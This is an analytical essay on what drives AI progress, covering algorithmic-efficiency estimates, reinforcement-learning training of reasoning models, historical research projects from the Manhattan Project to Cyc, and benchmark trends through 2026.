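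The table includes figures that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected from several studies.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected pre-training changes, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Depends heavily on the exponents |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64×, as later updated |
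| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6×; other methods give 10× and 20× | 2× to 50×; 2× to 400×; 7× to 40× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16× to 60×; about 20× expected next year | 2× to 200× for the expected figure |
| Epoch AI, the article's best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

These estimates measure different things, so their average would mean little. MIRI measures how quickly developers become able to match another model's existing ability with less compute. They can do this partly by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI mentions an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation saves compute for whoever trains the smaller model, but it requires someone to have trained the larger one first.

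The trend lines can also depend on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by 5^12, or over 200 million-fold, in a year. Epoch AI discards such results, but still thinks that efficiency likely improves severalfold a year because different methods support that estimate.

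Epoch AI guesses that methods improve tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate methods would have improved about a million-fold between them, although both are transformers with broadly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks better data and gains that depend on scale both help explain this, but isn't sure they explain all of it. Either way, a fast yearly rate is poor evidence of a steady flow of new principles.

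### Are reasoning models a new idea?

These estimates mostly leave out reasoning models, because few companies publish how much compute they use after pre-training. Ho and Berg attribute a tenfold gain to early reasoning models, which would make them one of the largest advances since the transformer. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024 but didn't publish its method. DeepSeek described a comparable method in January 2025 in its technical report *DeepSeek-R1*.

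The most informative experiment in that report is R1-Zero. It began with DeepSeek-V3 straight after pre-training, without any examples of good reasoning written for the purpose. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question, and writes a group of separate solutions.
2. A program rewards each solution if its final answer is right and if it keeps the reasoning apart from the answer, as instructed.
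3. The training algorithm compares each reward, r, with the rest of the group by calculating (r − average reward) / standard deviation.
4. It makes the tokens in above-average solutions more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely.

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions, 4 of them are right, and a right answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm therefore strongly reinforces the rare successes and slightly weakens each of the common failures. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

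During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek had the model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%. The version of the report published in *Nature* later that year gives an average of 77.9% rather than 71.0%. As training went on, the solutions grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. According to the *Nature* version, this training took about 101,000 chip-hours, which added about 4% to the 2.788 million that DeepSeek reported for V3.

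R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek trained on several thousand readable examples before RL, then on about 800,000 examples afterward, followed by more RL. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest.

Most parts of the method are older than R1.

| Part of the method | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Making rewarded outputs more likely | REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992 |
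| Comparing solutions within a group | A method from DeepSeek's own 2024 work on mathematics, which simplified a 2017 OpenAI algorithm |
| Writing out the steps before answering | Chain-of-thought prompting, which Google researchers described in 2022 |
| Training a model on its own reasoning when the answer is right | STaR, a 2022 method from researchers at Stanford and Google |

This history supports calling R1 an application of known principles, but it doesn't settle the question. The transformer also had older parts, since researchers were already using attention in recurrent networks before 2017. Its new step was to build a language network without the recurrent part. If using older parts ruled out a new principle, the transformer wouldn't count as one either.

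Reasoning training would have a strong claim to be a new principle if it gave models abilities that the same amount of extra pre-training could not provide, or if its advantage grew with scale as the transformer's did. R1-Zero makes the first condition plausible for mathematics, since it is hard to imagine 4% more pre-training having a similar effect. But DeepSeek didn't run that comparison, and a high score on one contest is weak evidence about tasks without checkable answers.

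The evidence on scale is suggestive at best. Forethought reports that nobody has measured how the gain from this kind of RL changes with compute, though it expects the gain to grow. One reason to expect this is that a weak model rarely succeeds, so it has little to learn from. A group of 16 solutions contains at least one success about 93% of the time if each has a 15.6% chance of being right, but less than 2% of the time if that chance is 0.1%. DeepSeek tried large-scale RL on a smaller model, Qwen-32B, which reached only 47.0% on the AIME. The same model reached 72.6% when trained on R1's solutions instead. This fits the view that RL works better on a stronger base, but two models from different companies aren't enough to establish a trend.

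On balance, reasoning models are better classified as an application of known principles, plus a great deal of engineering effort. Developers who adopt the method keep the transformer, the pre-trained model and a decades-old way of learning from reward. Those who moved from LSTMs to transformers had to replace the network and train from scratch. Measurements showing that the gain grows steeply with compute would be a good reason to reclassify reasoning models.

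Forecasts that count big ideas, such as Scott Alexander's, depend heavily on whether reasoning models qualify as one. Under his rule, the wait for the next big idea is much shorter if reasoning models count as the most recent one.

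## Large projects that built on right and on wrong principles

The measurements of past progress in language models come from a line of work that succeeded, so they can't show what happens when people put years of organised effort into a principle that turns out to be wrong, or into a sound one before they have the means to use it. Older projects provide examples of both.

### The Manhattan Project

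In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Physicists soon showed that each split, or fission, releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Whether this ends in an explosion depends mainly on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A single fission leads to k^n fissions in the nth round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, about 80 rounds are enough to split a kilogram of uranium-235, and in a bomb they take about a millionth of a second.

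Physicists could measure what determines k long before anyone had a bomb. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a reactor in which k rose just above 1, so they knew that a chain reaction worked. The remaining problem was mostly production. The Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion. Over 90% of the money went on factories and on making the uranium-235 and plutonium, and the rest went on developing and producing the weapons.

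But nobody knew which designs would work, so the managers paid for several at once. They separated uranium-235 with magnets and by forcing a gas through porous barriers, and later added a third method they had at first passed over. The simplest bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors contained too much of an isotope that splits spontaneously. A plutonium gun would have gone off before the pieces had come together properly, wasting most of the material. Los Alamos dropped the plutonium gun and concentrated on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

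The implosion design worked in a test in July 1945. In August the United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki. If Los Alamos had worked only on gun designs, it would have had no way to use its plutonium, despite correct physics and an enormous budget. This supports pursuing several routes in parallel, even when the principle isn't in doubt.

### Deep Blue

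Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a method the mathematician Claude Shannon had outlined in 1949. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on to a fixed depth, and gives each final position a score. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move.

Early researchers disagreed about how to build chess computers. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes an "emulation camp", which wanted computers to reason about chess as people do, and an "engineering camp", which would accept whatever worked. The engineers took the lead in the 1970s, when they found that each extra ply of search added about 200 points to a program's chess rating. In 1980 the deep-searching machine Belle easily won a world championship play-off against a more selective program that examined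 fewer moves. Even so, according to *Computer Chess and Search*, AI researchers were slow to accept that deeper search could make up for missing knowledge.

The 200-point rule gave the engineers a forecast. An extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 6, if the program uses alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it finds one reply that refutes it. A machine s times as fast therefore searches log(s)/log(6) plies deeper, and

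rating gain = 200 × log(s)/log(6)

Hsu and colleagues' chess machine, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions a second and had a rating of about 2600. Doubling the speed adds about 77 rating points, and a thousandfold increase adds about 770. They planned a successor that would examine a billion positions a second and predicted that it would reach 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. They thought it might beat him as soon as 1992. Kasparov agreed that such a machine might defeat most grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

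The successor was later and slower than planned, but we can still compare its results with the rule. In the standard rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points.

| Match against Kasparov | Positions per second | Score implied by the rule, out of 6 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | 50–100 million | 4.4 to 4.8 | 2 |
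| May 1997 | 126 million on average in longer searches | About 5 | 3.5 |

The rule seems to have overstated how well the machine would do against Kasparov, though six games are too few for a precise test. Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the 1996 match was level after four games, but Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice".

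IBM's engineers roughly doubled the machine's speed for the rematch, which by the rule adds only 77 points. But according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), they spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which scores positions. They expanded it from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, partly in response to mistakes in the 1996 games. The winning machine had 480 special-purpose chips and a good deal of chess knowledge that people had added by hand.

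The statistical evidence for the rule was also weaker than it looked. Researchers had tested it by having a program play against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper, often for only 20 games. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) showed that 20 games were too few. If the deeper version scores 75% over 20 games, Heinz's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%, or an advantage of about 40 to 480 rating points. With the same score over 1,000 games, the interval narrows to about 170 to 220 points. Heinz ran 17,150 games with a leading commercial program and found diminishing returns. As both versions searched deeper, the one with the extra ply won less often and drew more.

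Better methods mattered as well as speed. A program that stops searching halfway through an exchange of pieces may score itself a knight ahead when it is about to lose that lead. Quiescence search avoids this by following the captures until the position settles. Hsu cites an early measurement in which it was worth four extra plies of search. Searching those plies would have meant examining up to a thousand times as many positions, while quiescence search required only two to four times as many. Its compute-equivalent gain was therefore as much as 250 to 500, though it left Shannon's principle unchanged.

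In *Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) attributed the whole achievement in computer chess to "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, careful adjustment of scores and, especially, a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. This is probably the best historical example of reaching a goal by applying effort and compute to a known principle. But the goal was only chess, and search alone was not enough for Go.

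### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks took longer to succeed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation as a way to train networks with several layers. Three years later Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used it to train a network to read handwritten postcodes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from about 7,300 digits. By the late 1990s banks were using a later version to read cheques.

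But success with digits didn't carry over to ordinary photographs. Other learning methods became more popular, and many researchers doubted that anyone could train networks with many layers effectively. In 2000 a funding agency would have seen 14 years of work, a few useful applications and no formula for predicting what a thousand times more compute would do.

The convincing result came in 2012, when AlexNet won a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, roughly 6,000 times as many as the postcode network, and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, roughly 160 times as many examples. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors made for video games. Neither the processors nor such a large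 set of labelled photographs existed in 1989.

AlexNet's designers also improved the method by using a simpler activation function. In a test on a smaller network, it cut the time needed to reach the same training error to a sixth. We can't say exactly how much of the gain came from this and how much from data and hardware. But they still used a layered network of the kind LeCun's group had used, and they still trained it with backpropagation. The principle had been sound for 26 years before researchers had the resources to show it.

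### Cyc and the Fifth Generation project

Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 after writing programs that found interesting mathematical ideas for a while and then ran out of them. He concluded that AI needed a large stock of common sense, and that people would have to write it down. Cyc's staff entered statements such as "You have to be awake to eat" in a logical language that a program could reason with. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of these statements, it would start learning by reading and by running its own experiments.

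In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms. By 2017 the project had taken about 2,000 person-years and had 24 million rules and assertions. It had received the effort Lenat thought it would probably need, and nearly a hundred times his minimum number of rules, but the expected takeoff in learning did not follow.

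MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready after 31 years. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, a history of the project, puts its cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls Cyc neither a success nor a failure, notes that the company was still in business after 40 years and expects Cyc's importance to become clearer as AI advances. Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), admires the experiment but thinks it showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone.

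Cyc's record doesn't rule out that ten times as many rules would have worked. Language models have made that much harder to believe, because they acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from ordinary text without anyone writing it out as rules. This undermines Lenat's plan to enter the knowledge by hand, but not Marcus's hope that explicit symbols will be part of the answer.

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the ten-year Fifth Generation project to build highly parallel computers for logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. The government spent over 50 billion yen. The target was 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, at a time when an ordinary workstation managed about 100,000. The project advanced parallel programming, but it failed commercially and didn't produce general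 intelligence. Meeting the speed target would still have left it doubtful whether faster logic would make a computer intelligent.

The United States responded to the Japanese plan with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on advanced hardware and AI between 1983 and 1993. Rivals often spend because they fear each other, so their budgets are weak evidence that a principle is sound or that a field is about to make rapid progress.

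### Controlled fusion

Fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei and powers the Sun, is a sound principle that has resisted engineering for decades. The United States released fusion energy in a bomb in 1952. A power station has to release it steadily, which means keeping the fuel hot and dense for long enough. The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 what "enough" means. For the easiest fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, a modern version of his condition is roughly

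n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10^21 keV·s/m³

where n is the density of the fuel, T is its temperature and τ measures how long it holds its heat. The best value achieved rose more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the 1990s. In 1997 the JET reactor in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

After that, progress slowed because the next step required a much larger machine. The governments behind ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule published in 2024, research starts in 2034 and operation with the full fuel mixture in 2039. A different approach reached a milestone in December 2022, when lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule and the capsule released 3.15. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules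 from the grid.

The physics of fusion is also only partly known. Heat escapes through turbulence that nobody could calculate reliably for a reactor of ITER's size, so ITER's designers extrapolated τ from a power law fitted to smaller machines. AI developers extrapolate scaling laws in much the same way. Engineers can use Lawson's condition to measure how far they have to go, but not to predict what the machine will cost or how long it will take to build.

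### Which signs separated the cases at the time

When a project's results fall short, its principle may be wrong, or it may be right but need more resources or more time to engineer. These cases can look alike from inside the project, because in each one the staff can name specific problems and more money seems likely to help. The table lists what people could have known before the outcome was clear.

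| Project | What could people predict from more effort? | What could test progress independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | When a chain reaction would sustain itself | Physical measurements, including a working reactor in 1942 |
| Deep Blue | Rating points per ply, though too optimistically | Tournaments and matches against people |
| Neural networks, 1986–2012 | Very little | Shared data sets, with good results on narrow tasks |
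| Cyc | The number of rules and person-years | Almost nothing; it did not compete on public benchmarks |
| Fifth Generation | Logical inferences per second | Sales, which were poor |
| Controlled fusion | How close the fuel was to Lawson's condition | Physical measurements |

A quantitative theory is a good sign only if it predicts the outcome people care about. Lenat made a reasonable estimate of the labour needed to build Cyc, but he had no measured relation between the number of rules and the ability to learn. Chess programmers did have a measured relation between search depth and playing strength. It was too optimistic, but they could discover this when their programs lost games.

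Independent tests seem more informative than theory. Before 2012, nobody had a formula for further progress in neural networks, but the networks could already read postcodes that their designers hadn't chosen to make them look good. An observer who demanded a theory would have rejected them. Teams also learn from tests what to fix, as IBM did from the 1996 match. Cyc's staff mostly judged their own progress, and a team that does this can add knowledge for decades without finding out that it isn't bringing them closer to their goal.

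A clear target and steady gains by physical measures don't help much in predicting when a project will succeed. Fusion researchers had both for decades, and they still don't have a power station. Someone who saw only the gains up to 1997 could easily have expected one by now.

By these signs, language models look more like chess machines than like Cyc. Scaling laws predict how a model's error falls with compute, and outsiders test the models on problems their developers didn't write. As with the 200-point rule, though, a forecast of one measure may miss weaknesses that matter in use, and developers still choose much of what they train for, often because a program can check the answers. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker, because general intelligence has no physical criterion of success like whether a bomb explodes with roughly the expected force. Definitions of AGI also differ,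 so people may disagree about how far away it is and even whether someone has already built it.

Famous projects are also a biased sample. People remember the Manhattan Project because it worked and Cyc because its failure was so long and expensive, while thousands of smaller efforts that ended quietly are missing from the list. Which projects count as successes also depends on when the list is made. Someone who compiled these cases in 1995 would have counted Deep Blue as unfinished and might have put neural networks with the disappointments. Even a successful project can abandon a sound idea. During the war, the Manhattan Project's managers stopped developing gas centrifuges for enriching uranium because the machines were too unreliable, but centrifuges later became the world's main enrichment method.

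## What more compute still buys

Extra compute still improves a language model's performance, whether developers use it during pre-training, during RL or while the finished model works on an answer. The amount of compute needed for a given gain differs greatly among the three. Since late 2024 the fastest measured progress has come from models that combine RL with long answers.

### One base model, with and without reasoning

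Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models without a reasoning stage, it rose by only 6 points a year.

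DeepSeek's models allow an unusually clean comparison, because R1 was V3 with reasoning training added. V3 scores 133.1 on the index, and R1, which came out less than a month later, scores 139.7. Ordinary models, which gain 6 points a year, would have needed about 13 months to improve that much. The extra RL cost little compared with V3's pre-training, but R1 also writes far longer answers, which makes each use more expensive.

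### The S-curve of reinforcement learning

Dwarkesh Patel's objection to Amodei was that RL has no public scaling law like the one for pre-training. The closest thing to one comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics chip. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. After every 100 training steps the model tried each of these 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of correct answers, or pass rate. They fitted this curve to the results:

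R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose a model starts at 30%, the ceiling is 61% and B is 2.

| RL compute | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate |
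|---|---|---|
| ¼ of C_mid | 6% | 32% |
| ½ of C_mid | 20% | 36% |
| C_mid | 50% | 46% |
| 2 × C_mid | 80% | 55% |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% | 59% |
| 8 × C_mid | 98% | 61% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000. The later results fell close to the extended curve. Extrapolating from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000 also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

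### Raising the ceiling or only reaching it sooner

A change in method can raise A, or it can leave A unchanged and let the model reach it with less compute. Khatri and colleagues sorted common design choices by which of these effects they have.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Keeping chips busy by writing new answers while the model is still updating | Reaches about the same ceiling sooner |
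| Rescaling rewards in a different way | Little difference |
| More exact arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% |
| A different formula for turning rewards into updates | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
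| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |

Raising the ceiling matters more than any reduction in compute. With a ceiling of 52%, no amount of RL will bring the model to 55%, so the compute-equivalent gain of a method that gets there has no finite value. The jump from 52% to 61% came from a numerical fix rather than a big idea. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to this mismatch. Calculating the last layer at higher precision reduces it.

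The ceilings also depended on the rest of the method. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most versions ended up near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it, though the researchers could estimate the ceilings only to within about 2 percentage points. Even the arithmetic repair made little difference to the small model once the other parts were in place, although it still helped the larger one. ScaleRL consists entirely of existing methods. So when an RL run levels off, the cause may be a fault that engineers can fix, and the plateau is only weak evidence that RL itself has reached its limit.

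Short runs can also favor the wrong setting. Smaller batches did better early on but fell behind as compute grew. Pre-training matters too, because it determines the model that RL starts from. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute.

It is harder to say whether leading models are near a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as an S-curve. This is because, as the worked table above shows, each doubling from half of C_mid to twice C_mid adds the same 30% of the possible gain. Amodei's log-linear gains could therefore come from either a curve with no ceiling or the middle of an S-curve. In the 2026 paper, forecasts from both formulas were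 highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so for coding and planning.

Khatri and colleagues also tested their main forecasts on problems from the same collection they trained on. They saw gains on a separate mathematics contest too. But their formula holds only when the model and training data are fixed, and it doesn't predict how well a skill will carry over to other work.

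### Ord's argument that the cheap gains are nearly over

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks RL has produced large gains for little added compute only because developers started with so little RL. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, each showing scores on the AIME mathematics contest over a hundredfold increase in compute. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL. Since the second line is about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take twice as many powers of ten, or 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later graph for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

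Ord then compares RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier studies suggest that matching such a step with test-time compute takes about 1,000 times more. As before, RL needs twice as many powers of ten, or a million times more. One reason may be that a model learns so little from each attempt in RL. It can write thousands of tokens and be told only whether the result was right or wrong, whereas in pre-training it learns from every token. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

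The price of this inefficiency depends on how much RL a developer already does. If pre-training costs 1 unit, the arithmetic looks like this.

| RL compute now | Total now | Total after 10 times more RL | Increase in the whole training bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2× |

By Ord's figures, each row adds the same improvement, about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord expected the other leading companies to get there soon, after which another jump or two would end the period when RL could be scaled cheaply. Another improvement as large as a GPT generation, from RL alone, would need a million times Grok 4's training compute. He calculates that this would take five new data centres for every chip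 in the existing one and five years of the world's electricity.

That would leave test-time compute, which users pay for on every question. Ord also thinks it gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. He concludes that developers may be "losing the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence."

### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that RL helps largely by making longer answers useful. Its first objection is that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold over eight months. Epoch very roughly estimates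 that costs generally fall by 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate, after two to three years, an answer that needs 100 times more test-time compute would cost what the shorter one cost at the start.

Epoch's second objection is that Ord reads his slopes from a few points on graphs without full scales, for models that OpenAI had little reason to train efficiently. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as the RL method DeepSeek had used for R1. In Ord's calculation, doubling the slope would be enough for RL to match test-time compute. But the ScaleRL comparison used much smaller runs than OpenAI's, so it shows only that the slope can change a lot with the method.

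The cost per answer can also rise because models now complete larger tasks, which naturally take more computation, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. This may not be a problem for a developer, but needing more compute for the same task is.

Newer evidence counts against the most pessimistic part of Ord's conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model, without writing out its reasoning, could do tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra can evidently do more without written reasoning than its predecessors could, so recent gains can't all come from longer answers. The test doesn't show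 whether the improvement came from more pre-training, better RL or some new method.

Ord is probably right that RL can no longer grow much without adding substantially to total training compute, since that follows from arithmetic once RL compute matches pre-training. His 10,000-fold figure is much less certain. Falling prices also don't remove the cost of being first, and total spending can rise while prices fall. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported that tokens were getting cheaper while use surged and corporate bills rose.

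### The trend on broad measures

Broad measures of AI capability had mostly not flattened through the autumn of 2026, as we would expect them to if returns to compute were collapsing. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. An earlier Epoch estimate put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

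Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the speed-up on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and seeing which best predicted later results. The index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score had all accelerated. Their best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not concentrated on. Its data start only about a year before reasoning models, though, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

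Scores rose fastest of all on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level. According to a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score when the level appeared in July 2025 was about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 97.6% for Astra fourteen months later. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in the problem set in between, but those errors can't explain most of a rise that large. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

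Other results from the same announcement look quite different.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench (reconstructing how software works) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
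| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Scores jump across the first three rows but level off across the last three, so neither group alone shows the full trend. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of effort, so the comparison doesn't hold test-time compute fixed either.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the suite it introduced in January 2026, compared with 165 days on the previous version. METR had changed both the tasks and the software that runs the tests, and these changes together shortened the estimate by a fifth. The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be more reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success, with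 an interval of 5 to 61 hours, but only 70 minutes for 80% success. The 50% figure had more than doubled since Opus 4.5, released about ten weeks earlier, but the 80% figure had grown by less than half.

By May 2026 models had become too capable for the suite, which METR warned could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

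Two reanalyses help show how far we can trust METR's time horizon trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to compare human completion time with difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. A tenfold rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability is growing steadily.

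Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that any of these trends describe ordinary work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such forecasts with OpenAI's records of research tasks. In those records, the length of task that models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable records. Even so, his comparison is a good reason to treat the trends as evidence mainly about well-defined tasks.

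### Why the trends can't assign the credit

A rising score doesn't reveal what raised it. Suppose a model's score S depends on its training compute C and on everything else that improves with time t, such as data, tuning and new ideas:

S = α·log₁₀(C) + β·t + a constant

Here α is the number of points gained from ten times more compute, and β is the number gained each year from everything else. If compute grows by a steady factor g every year, the index S rises by α·log₁₀(g) + β points a year, and only that sum can be estimated from the data. If compute grows fourfold a year and the index rises 14 points a year, compute could account for the whole rise (α = 23, β = 0) or about half of it (α = 12, β = 7). Both fit the past equally well, and more years of the same steady growth would not distinguish them.

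The inputs also changed together in 2024. Epoch's study of the acceleration reports that larger test-time budgets, heavier use of RL and written reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so its line for "reasoning models" reflects their combined effect.

In April 2026, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* predicted that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's base model "Spud" would show how much improvement was left in making models bigger. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Spud's pre-training run held "maybe two years worth of research". He had also spent most of the previous 18 months on the chips and software for such runs. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 (Kantrowitz, 2026, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 "Spud," AI Model Moats*), so size, engineering and research findings reached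 users in one product.

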